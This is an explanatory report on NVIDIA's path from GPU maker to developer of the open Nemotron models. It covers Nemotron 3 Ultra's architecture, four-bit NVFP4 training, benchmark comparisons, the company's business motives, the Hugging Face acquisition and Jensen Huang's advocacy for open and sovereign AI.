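# NVIDIA's shift from chip supplier to open frontier model developer

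## From training software to Nemotron: how NVIDIA became a model developer

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train and run large AI models. Chips remain its main business. It has also published software for training language models since 2019, and has released its own language models under the name Nemotron since November 2023. The largest so far, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out on 4 June 2026.

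A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further for tasks such as reasoning, conversation and tool use.

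Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. In older designs, every token passes through all of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, while the much smaller number of parameters active for each token largely determines how much computation that token requires. Throughput is the number of tokens a given set of chips produces per second across all users.

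Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Users can access a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service. NVIDIA uses "open model" to mean more than open weights, because it also publishes the training recipe and whatever training data it is allowed to redistribute.

### Megatron-LM and NeMo

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. It is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. As models grew, those matrices and the memory needed to train them outgrew a single GPU. Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA first released publicly in 2019, cuts up the matrices themselves. Part of each layer computes f(XA)B, where X is the input, A and B are weight matrices, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. Megatron-LM can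 give one GPU the first half of A's columns (A₁) and the first half of B's rows (B₁), and give a second GPU the other halves. Each GPU computes its own product, and the two products add up to exactly the original result:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

The GPUs exchange data only to do that addition. With more chips, the software cuts more slices. But the exchange happens in every layer at every training step, so the method works well only when the links between chips are very fast, and NVIDIA sells those links too.

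Bryan Catanzaro, the NVIDIA vice president who named Megatron, explained its purpose in January 2026 in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He recalled that after the transformer appeared in 2017, some other companies claimed, even in official blog posts, that developers had to build large transformers without NVIDIA. NVIDIA responded with Megatron to show that its systems could train state-of-the-art transformers. Catanzaro did not name the companies and thinks they later withdrew the statements, so the account of their claims rests on his memory.

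Megatron was not designed to be easy to use, and Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, remembered its reputation for being very difficult. Four NVIDIA teams now share the engineering and have at times had to merge diverging versions. Lambert says founders of new language-model companies now tell him to "just use Megatron". NeMo, a second package from the same period, covers more of the work around the training run, including data preparation, evaluation and deployment.

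In October 2021 NVIDIA and Microsoft presented Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model they trained with Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. The model was still a demonstration of that software. Neither company published the weights, so outside developers could learn from the training method but not build on the model.

### The first Nemotron models

NVIDIA's path from demonstrating software to training its own models was indirect. For about a year, it also adapted models from Meta. The table follows Lambert's timeline for Interconnects, with Megatron-Turing NLG and the 2026 releases added.

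| Date | Release | What NVIDIA was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | Demonstrating software |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Demonstrating software, with Microsoft |
| November 2023 | Nemotron-3 8B | Training its own small model for business users of NeMo |
| February 2024 | Nemotron-4 15B | Training its own multilingual model, on 8 trillion tokens |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | Training its own large model, mainly as a source of synthetic training data |
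| October 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Adapting Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| March–June 2025 | Nemotron-H | Training its own models on a new architecture |
| May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron | Adapting Llama again, for reasoning |
| September 2025 | Nemotron Nano 2 | Training its own small reasoning model |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Training its own model |
| March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | Training its own model |
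| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Training its own model |

NVIDIA restarted its numbering of Nemotron generations, so the hyphenated numbers in older model names refer to generations in the earlier numbering. Nemotron-3 8B (2023) is not part of the Nemotron 3 family that began in December 2025, and Nemotron-4 340B (2024) is unrelated to the Nemotron 4 family that NVIDIA announced in December 2026.

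NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B as three models: a base model, a version trained further to follow instructions, and a reward model to score answers. A developer could have the instruction-following model write many answers, keep those the reward model rated highly, and train another model on them. The release was in effect a tool for making other models, similar to Megatron.

NVIDIA did less of the training itself for the Llama models, because Meta had already done the expensive pretraining and released the weights. NVIDIA added post-training, which in 2024 used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences that NVIDIA also published. Nemotron-H, which NVIDIA pretrained itself, introduced a hybrid design that combines transformer attention with Mamba layers, which need less computation. Nemotron Nano 2 and the Nemotron 3 family also use this design. In 2025 NVIDIA also began to release large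 amounts of pretraining data. Few organisations do this, partly because of the legal risk, and Catanzaro said the company had earlier been "a little gun-shy" about such investments.

### One project out of several

Catanzaro credits much of the progress in 2025 to a reorganisation. NVIDIA gives its researchers considerable freedom to choose their work, and he says several groups had started overlapping language-model efforts. One group had a model and another had a dataset, they hardly acknowledged each other's work in their papers, and each effort needed its own GPUs. His description fits the spring of 2025, when Nemotron-H and the Llama-based reasoning models came out within months of each other, built on different foundations.

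Over roughly a year and a half, Catanzaro and two other leaders, Jonathan Cohen and Kari Briski, persuaded the groups to join up. Catanzaro considered forbidding AI publications outside Nemotron but decided against it because he expected it to cause resentment. Instead, the leaders divided the project into about twenty areas, each under one person whom they call the pilot in command. Staff submit ideas through an internal website, and the pilot in command works out which experiments would prove or disprove them. The team then combines perhaps a hundred ideas and tests whether the result beats the previous version. Catanzaro calls this an integration study, in contrast to an ordinary ablation study, which isolates the contribution of one idea.

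In January 2026 Catanzaro estimated that about 500 people were working nearly full-time on Nemotron, on everything from number formats to speech recognition. About 2,000 were invited to that week's all-hands meeting. The project's boundaries are not sharply defined (the speech team had joined only within the past year), and he put the true number somewhere between the two. Catanzaro is an insider describing his own success, and he doesn't separate the effect of the new structure from the effect of the extra resources NVIDIA put into open models during the same year.

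### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Ultra has 550 billion total parameters, close to the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, but only 55 billion are active for any one token. According to NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 experts, and the router picks 22 of them per token. Before a token reaches the experts, the layer compresses its representation from 8,192 numbers to 2,048, which reduces the computation each expert needs.

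The Mamba layers also reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. In an attention layer, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones and keeps a record of each in memory, so computation and memory use grow with the length of the text. A Mamba layer instead carries forward a fixed-size summary. Ultra keeps some attention layers because they retrieve exact details better, and uses Mamba for much of the rest. It also has extra components that predict further tokens ahead. The main model checks several of these predictions in one pass, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one.

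NVIDIA pretrained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, largely in NVFP4, its own four-bit number format. The engineers chose the data mixture for variety in the first 15 trillion tokens and for quality in the last 5 trillion. Filtered or rewritten web pages made up about 49% of the first mixture and 38% of the second. A further phase extended the length of text Ultra can handle to 1 million tokens. In post-training, the engineers made more than ten specialised teacher models, which corrected Ultra's own output token by token.

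NVIDIA trained the model from scratch, but it used open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba to write or clean parts of the new training datasets, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases. In a test on an unfinished version of the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, the new legal data raised average accuracy on the LegalBench tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

NVIDIA released the base model, the post-trained model, a compressed four-bit version, and the reward model that it used to score answers during post-training. It also released the recipes, the reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks that the model practises on) and new datasets, including 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. Few developers of models this large publish as much. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* notes that the OpenMDW-1.1 licence makes the weights, data and code freely available.

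#### How fast it is

NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that the model's throughput is 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi-K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen-3.5, with "on-par" accuracy. All three competitors are Chinese open-weight models. The test used 8,000-token inputs and 64,000-token outputs on NVIDIA's GB200 systems. Long outputs favor Ultra because attention needs more computing resources as the text grows, so using Mamba saves the most there.

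A larger difficulty is that NVIDIA ran Ultra on TensorRT-LLM, its own serving software, and the other three models on vLLM, an open-source alternative. Serving software strongly affects throughput, so the ratios reflect both the model and the software, and readers cannot separate the two effects using the published figures. Ultra's design probably does account for part of the advantage, because Ultra activates more parameters per token than any of its three rivals (55 billion, against 40, 32 and 17 billion), which by itself should make it slower.

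Outside measurements support a more modest claim, that Ultra is fast for its size. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured over 400 tokens per second on a pre-release deployment that it evaluated in partnership with NVIDIA. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports about 183 for the public service. Both figures measure the speed of a single answer rather than the throughput of a whole system. If a set of chips yields several times as many tokens, sellers should be able to charge less, yet the median price for Ultra's output is $2.30 per million tokens, against $1.84 for large open-weight models generally. Prices also depend on competition, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest a fivefold advantage.

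#### How capable it is

Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. At launch, its *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave Ultra 47.7 points, the best result for any American open-weight model and ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39.2. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9, about six points more than Ultra, although NVIDIA had described the two models as comparable. The strongest closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*.

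The index has since become much harder because its makers replace tests as models master them. The same model's score drops with each revision. Nemotron 3 Super had 36 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in March and 26 when Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it again in August. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, made the index harder still. Scores in this table can therefore be compared within a column but not between columns.

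| | June 2026 index | Version 5 index |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.7 | 12 |
| Best Chinese models with released weights | Kimi K2.6: 53.9 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3: 32 each |
| Best closed model | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

The right-hand column gives the rivals' scores as of late October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 46 by then, but the company had not yet released the model's weights. Among closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 65.

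Ultra scores 12 points in Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*, half the median of 24 for open-weight models of its size class. It still does well on older tests, with 86.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its low overall score comes from newer tests of long, independent work. It scored 0.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 67%, and 0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most open-weight models did badly on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Ultra dates from June, so it is competing with models several months younger. But NVIDIA says it built Ultra for this kind of long-running autonomous work.

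Whether Ultra is a frontier model depends on the measure. In June it was on the frontier of speed and capability combined, because no other model in Artificial Analysis' tests was both faster and more capable. It was also the leading American open-weight model at the time, and an unusually complete release. But it has never been at the frontier of capability alone. Closed models led in June and have since widened their lead, with Chinese open-weight models between them and Ultra. Ultra takes 4.7 minutes per task on the newer index, against a median of 14.2 for comparable models, but that speed is of little use on tests where nearly all the answers fail.

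### Nemotron 3.5 and Nemotron 4

NVIDIA's releases since Ultra have been smaller models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the successor to Nano, was released on 11 August 2026 with 31.6 billion total and 3.6 billion active parameters. Artificial Analysis gave it 24 points on the August index, nine more than Nano and only two fewer than Nemotron 3 Super, which is about four times as large. It scores 6 on the version 5 tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3.5 Lightningの知能、性能、料金の分析*. NVIDIA promotes Lightning more for how cheaply it can be adapted than for its test scores. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (2026), Briski gave the example of CodeRabbit, a software company that spent about two hours and $85 post-training Lightning to direct requests to other models.

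Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed in October. It has 120 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. NVIDIA trained it on about 26 trillion tokens, more than Ultra received, and says it matches the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) also describes Bolt, a 74-billion-parameter model based on Super VL. NVIDIA stores Bolt's weights at about two bits each so that it fits into 24 gigabytes of memory, the amount on a good desktop graphics card. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, due in mid-December 2026, has 8 billion parameters and makes quick choices inside larger systems, such as whether a customer's request needs a bigger model or a person.

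NVIDIA's next attempt at a very large model is Nemotron 4. On 11 August 2026 The Information reported, citing several employees, that the largest version would have at least 1 trillion parameters, nearly twice Ultra's total. According to the Reuters summary in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), NVIDIA had not completed final training, and employees thought the model could be ready as early as late autumn. The company did not confirm the details but pointed to earlier remarks that it was working on Nemotron 4.

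On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced that the first member of the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027, with a new architecture and with data and expertise from the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partner companies. In *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reported that Ultra and Lightning versions will follow. NVIDIA's press release describes Super in the present tense, as a model that "delivers" tokens five times faster with "frontier accuracy", but the company has not released the weights, so outside testers cannot yet check either claim.

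## What NVIDIA gains from models it gives away

NVIDIA charges nothing for Nemotron, so it has to recover the cost elsewhere. Catanzaro told Interconnects in a January 2026 interview that the company spends the money for two reasons, not out of charity: it has to train models itself to know what chips to design, and it sells more chips when more people build with AI.

Only the argument about selling more chips explains why NVIDIA gives the models away, because the company could learn what it needs to know about chips by training models privately.

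### Training models to design chips

NVIDIA's systems run a narrow set of calculations very fast. Catanzaro estimates that NVIDIA leaves about 99% of all computing workloads to other companies' processors. Its engineers therefore have to choose which calculations to speed up, and for AI the right choice depends on the details of the models. They need to know how many bits each number requires and whether developers will use sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. They also need to know how a mixture of experts distributes its work, because that affects the network between the chips.

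NVIDIA can't get the findings that matter most for chip design by surveying its customers. Catanzaro said that Meta, for example, helps as much as it can, but these findings are expensive to produce and so are "very closely held".

NVIDIA's GPUs have supported sparsity since the Ampere generation launched in 2020, but Catanzaro thinks developers still don't use it enough. By contrast, NVIDIA could test NVFP4, its four-bit number format, on a very large model of its own.

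### How NVFP4 works

For years developers trained large models mostly in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory, move between chips faster and need simpler circuits to multiply. But NVFP4's four bits allow only 16 patterns. One bit is for the sign, two are for the exponent and one is for the fraction, which gives eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

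A format with so few sizes is usable because small groups of numbers share a scale factor. Suppose a group contains 0.012, −0.031 and 0.060. The largest number should become 6, so the scale is 0.01. Dividing by the scale gives 1.2, −3.1 and 6, which round to 1, −3 and 6. The chip later multiplies these by the scale to get 0.010, −0.030 and 0.060. In NVFP4, a group has 16 numbers and the scale takes up eight bits, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale.

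Training adds two difficulties. First, one very large number in a group forces a large scale, and most of the others then round to zero. In part of the calculation, NVIDIA's engineers therefore apply a Hadamard transform before rounding, which mixes the numbers to spread the large one over the whole group. Second, if the chip always rounded gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, to the nearest value, small errors in the same direction could build up over many steps. The engineers instead round gradients at random, with odds that make the average correct. For example, 1.2 becomes 1 in 60% of cases and 1.5 in 40%.

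Even so, NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers, the attention projections and several other sensitive parts in higher precision than four bits, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

### The Ultra experiment

To measure how much the four-bit NVFP4 format was hurting Ultra, the engineers took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens of pretraining. They switched every number in each copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. They compared its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, with the NVFP4 run's loss.

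| Copy taken after | Loss gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Loss gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The gap averaged less than 0.4% in all three comparisons, smaller than the gaps NVIDIA had seen on smaller models. This gives a chip designer a reason to devote more of the chip to four-bit arithmetic, because developers could use it to train very large models as well as to run finished ones. The list of model parts kept in higher precision also helps the designer estimate how much of the chip must still handle it.

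NVIDIA did not train a second Ultra in 16 bits from the beginning for comparison. The BF16 copies started from weights already trained in four bits, and each ran for only about 1/270 of the full pretraining. NVIDIA defends this shortcut by citing earlier work in which a late switch to BF16 recovered much of the lost accuracy. The comparison also measured only loss, and a small difference in loss doesn't guarantee a small difference in performance on tasks such as long coding projects.

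The 0.03% in the last row is hard to interpret, although it looks like the best result. When the engineers trained that copy for longer, its loss diverged, meaning that training became unstable. The NVFP4 run diverged in much the same way, and the gap between them shrank towards zero as they diverged. Switching to 16 bits did not stop the instability, so the four-bit format probably wasn't sustaining it, although earlier four-bit training could have started it.

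The code that performs the four-bit multiplications is open source, but a developer who copies the method gets the full benefit only on chips with circuits for NVIDIA's format. Publishing the findings can therefore help NVIDIA sell the chips based on them.

### Open models as a complement to chips

Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. In his second reason, Catanzaro treats models and chips as complements. Most developers of large models need to earn money from the models, but NVIDIA earns its money from its systems, so it can publish datasets and the results of expensive experiments that other companies would want to keep private. If someone starts an AI project because of one of these datasets, NVIDIA may gain a customer even if that person never uses a Nemotron model.

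Catanzaro compares AI to the internet. He argues that retailers and hospitals could each work out their own, very different uses for the internet because it was built on open technologies. Similarly, he expects companies to do more with AI if they can customise it themselves.

But closed models also run on chips, many of them NVIDIA's, so a customer who switches from a closed model to an open one may bring NVIDIA less revenue. In a hypothetical example, a group of customers spends $10 million a year on closed models, and 30% of that, or $3 million, reaches NVIDIA through the chips the labs buy or rent. The customers then switch to a free open model and spend $4 million a year running it. NVIDIA's share of their spending rises to half, because they no longer pay for a lab's research and profit, but its revenue falls to $2 million.

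At the same 50% share, the open model has to bring in $2 million of new spending to make up the difference, and NVIDIA gains only from spending beyond that. The new spending could come from people who couldn't afford AI before or weren't allowed to send their data to an outside service. It could also come from the same customers, who have saved $6 million. If they spend a third of that on running more AI, NVIDIA breaks even.

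The result depends heavily on the closed lab's hardware. If the lab in the example ran mostly on custom chips and only 10% of its revenue reached NVIDIA, NVIDIA would receive $1 million before the switch and $2 million after it, even without any new spending. The complement argument is therefore strongest for customers of the labs that depend least on NVIDIA.

The share of revenue that goes to NVIDIA isn't public for either closed labs or businesses that run open models. It is also unclear how much spending on open models is new and how much has moved from closed ones. Many Nemotron users could have run another open model on the same NVIDIA chips, so even if open models helped NVIDIA in those cases, Nemotron itself added nothing.

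### Chinese models, Meta and CUDA

The lead of Chinese open models is an odd motive for NVIDIA to give away its own, though reporters and analysts often cite it. Chinese developers do have the strongest open-weight models, but a company in Texas that runs Alibaba's Qwen on NVIDIA GPUs is still an NVIDIA customer. NVIDIA even used Qwen to prepare some of Ultra's training data. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, NVIDIA has warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin are a risk to its business. If Chinese models only took business away from NVIDIA, restrictions on them would help it.

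China's lead in open models makes more sense as a motive for Nemotron if NVIDIA is worried about losing access to Chinese models or control over how they develop. Governments may restrict these models, and some buyers already avoid them. Chinese developers could also start designing them for Chinese chips first. In any of these cases, NVIDIA would want a good open model that doesn't depend on China, so Nemotron can be worth funding even in years when it adds little to chip sales.

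Meta used to provide much of this insurance at its own expense. Its Llama models were the main American open-weight family, and NVIDIA built on them until May 2025. Lambert told Catanzaro in the Interconnects interview that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made an excellent case for open models and then changed his mind. Catanzaro said that closed models were doing well and that open development "could use some more energy", but he didn't say that NVIDIA was filling the gap. The timing fits Lambert's reading, but NVIDIA was already pretraining its own Nemotron models in 2023, well before Meta pulled back.

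The oldest motive is keeping developers on CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for programming its GPUs. Catanzaro himself switched to CUDA as a graduate student at Berkeley. He was working on machine learning with a different kind of chip in 2006 when NVIDIA's chief scientist, David Kirk, came to show CUDA to researchers there. Catanzaro moved one piece of his program to CUDA in about fifteen minutes. It ran roughly 200 times faster than his ordinary single-threaded processor code, and he dropped his old approach. He also credits NVIDIA's support for open research with helping to produce AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Two other academics, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained it on GPUs.

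Lambert argues that open models now serve the same purpose. If researchers work with models that run best on CUDA, their next inventions will probably run best there too, which puts rivals such as AMD at a disadvantage. Catanzaro replied that NVIDIA welcomes competition and isn't trying to prevent it, but he also called the company "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community". The two statements are compatible, since NVIDIA can keep developers by being useful to them. According to Fortune (2026), a strong open ecosystem gives customers options outside the closed labs and ties more of the market to NVIDIA's hardware.

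### The $26 billion figure

In March 2026 Wired reported that NVIDIA would spend $26 billion on open models over five years. It took the sum from a financial filing and said that NVIDIA executives had confirmed the plan. In its filings, though, NVIDIA describes multi-year agreements to rent computing capacity from other companies for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud computing service. Nemotron is only one part of NVIDIA's research and development, and DGX Cloud serves outside customers.

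The figure is therefore a poor measure of what open models cost. It overstates the cost if NVIDIA uses some of the rented capacity for other work, but it also leaves out salaries and any training on machines that NVIDIA owns. The total changes as NVIDIA signs new agreements and pays off old ones. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* gives $29 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, alongside $279 billion of commitments for supply and capacity.

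Fortune went further than Wired and wrote in August 2026 that NVIDIA had "already invested tens of billions" in its own open models. This is hard to believe. NVIDIA spent $13.0 billion on all research and development in the nine months to October 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q*, and $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. For Fortune's figure to be right, open models would have had to take up a very large part of NVIDIA's research spending, which also covers chips.

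Even the full $26 billion, spread over five years, would be small for NVIDIA. It comes to about $5.2 billion a year. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and at that rate a year of the programme would cost about four days of sales.

According to the same results, NVIDIA keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. For the programme to earn back $5.2 billion, it would have to add about $7 billion of sales a year, or 1.5% of NVIDIA's current annual rate. NVIDIA's revenue has just doubled in a year, so nobody could detect a 1.5% effect. The company can therefore easily afford to act on the complement argument without knowing whether it is true, and better chip designs alone might cover the cost.

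### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

NVIDIA announced a much more direct investment in open models on 3 September 2026, when it said it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. Huang (2026), then NVIDIA's chief executive, gave the price as $12,930,300,000 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. About $11.9 billion of this goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion goes into shares for employees who stay. Huang said that the site has more than 18 million users and holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. NVIDIA has contributed more than 500 of the models and 250 of the datasets, and Huang calls the company the site's largest contributor.

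Huang said that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had approached him about a sale. Hugging Face had earlier refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA, according to Fortune. Huang's stated reasons were that NVIDIA could make the site more reliable and improve how it tests and runs models.

Outside observers add more commercial reasons. Hugging Face sells hosting that runs on NVIDIA GPUs, and Fortune suggests that NVIDIA could use it to sell cloud capacity that NVIDIA has guaranteed for customers but they leave unused. In *Nvidia*, Morningstar considers the deal immaterial to the company's financial results but expects it to strengthen NVIDIA's position among open-source developers. Hugging Face is also one of the few organisations whose open pretraining datasets Lambert has ranked among the best, so NVIDIA would be buying a leading producer of training data as well as a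 website. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, the analyst Jason Andersen was less convinced and wondered how NVIDIA would build a business on other companies' models and data.

Most of the worry about the deal concerns neutrality. Developers use Hugging Face with models from every company and chips from every maker. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which compete with NVIDIA, invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), and will now receive part of the purchase price. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the possibility that NVIDIA will steer developers towards its own products. It could do this without banning anything, for instance by making its own chips the default or making sure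 that new models work on them first. Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) points out that Delangue himself had warned about the concentration of power in AI before the sale.

Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other clouds and chips. He also wrote that developers would not have to use NVIDIA's hardware. Michael Monaghan, of the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that neutrality is also in NVIDIA's interest because it keeps developers on the site.

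Monaghan's argument is convincing for models. NVIDIA profits from almost any open model that people run on its chips, including those of its Chinese competitors, so it would lose by hiding them. The argument is weaker for hardware, where NVIDIA loses a sale each time a developer moves to an AMD chip. Huang's promise is also narrowest here, since a site can favour NVIDIA's chips without requiring them. The company's position was broader in December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the platform would not favour NVIDIA's hardware over competing chips. By then Huang was no longer chief executive, so his successors will have to keep the promise.

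The US Justice Department is looking into the same problem. Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department has also been investigating NVIDIA's wider conduct for years, including whether it pressured chip buyers, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). NVIDIA declined to comment on the inquiry. The deal still needs regulatory approval, and on 4 December NVIDIA was still aiming to complete it in the first half of 2027.

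## Jensen Huang's case for open models and sovereign AI

Huang's promises about Hugging Face came late in a long public campaign for open models. The campaign grew out of his case for sovereign AI, which means a country's ability to build and run AI with its own data, infrastructure and people. By July 2026 he was arguing that countries should own their AI and that open models make this practical. He also argued that open models spread innovation and improve security, and he defended Chinese models while officials in Washington were considering a ban.

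### From Dubai to the open letter

Huang made the case for sovereign AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, in a conversation with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Caulfield reported the conversation in *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog. Huang said every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence", because a country's AI records its culture, history and common sense. Al Olama asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country. Huang said he would first put the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model, and that building the infrastructure was "not that costly". On the same day, Moro Hub, part of Dubai's electricity and water authority, announced that it would build a data centre with NVIDIA.

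At Davos on 21 January 2026, Huang compared AI to electricity and roads and said every country should have it as part of its infrastructure. He called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource". According to Lokmat Times' *Jensen Huang on AI* (2026), he also said that open models now make it feasible for countries to stop relying on imported AI. Countries could then follow his advice from Dubai at much lower cost, by adapting an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

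NVIDIA also sells to the closed labs, and Huang was careful not to argue against them. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open," he said at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, in March 2026. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Briski quotes the remark alongside news of the launch of the Nemotron Coalition. The coalition's first project is a base model that NVIDIA and the French company Mistral are developing together.

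In July he became more combative. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he told Axios on 21 July, referring to Chinese models (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*). Three days later he published his first post on X, sharing an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". He wrote in the post that open models "enable sovereignty" and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*, 2026).

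### The dispute over Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. NVIDIA's shares fell along with those of other chip companies, and the Trump administration reportedly began to consider banning Chinese open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the aims of a ban as preventing a serious cyberattack and keeping America's lead.

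Part of the argument was about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. This costs far less than training a model to learn the same abilities from raw text. According to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from an American model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said that Chinese models contained "watermarks" of American ones.

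Huang told Axios that learning from other sources of knowledge is "fundamental to intelligence", but that companies should face consequences if they break contracts or violate privacy. NVIDIA has its own reason to defend training on other models' output, because it used Alibaba's Qwen models to write some of Ultra's training data. However, Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights for others to use, while the complaint against Moonshot concerns a closed model.

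#### Who signed the letter

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) carries the names of 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both appear on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had passed 270 names by 3 August, but Anthropic does not. Reports from 24 July that OpenAI had not joined were correct at the time.

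The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that they did not mention China or Moonshot. They wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying, without broad limits on distillation.

OpenAI's position on open models was always mixed, so its signature was not a reversal. It had released open-weight models in 2025. In February 2026 it warned a House committee that Chinese competitors were distilling its models, according to Aigazine. Two days before the letter appeared, a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly.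 OpenAI could sign the letter without giving up its complaint about distillation, because the letter treats unlawful extraction from closed models as a legitimate concern.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his position in a post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. What worries him most is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's, and such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. Amodei wants three things instead of a ban:

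- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

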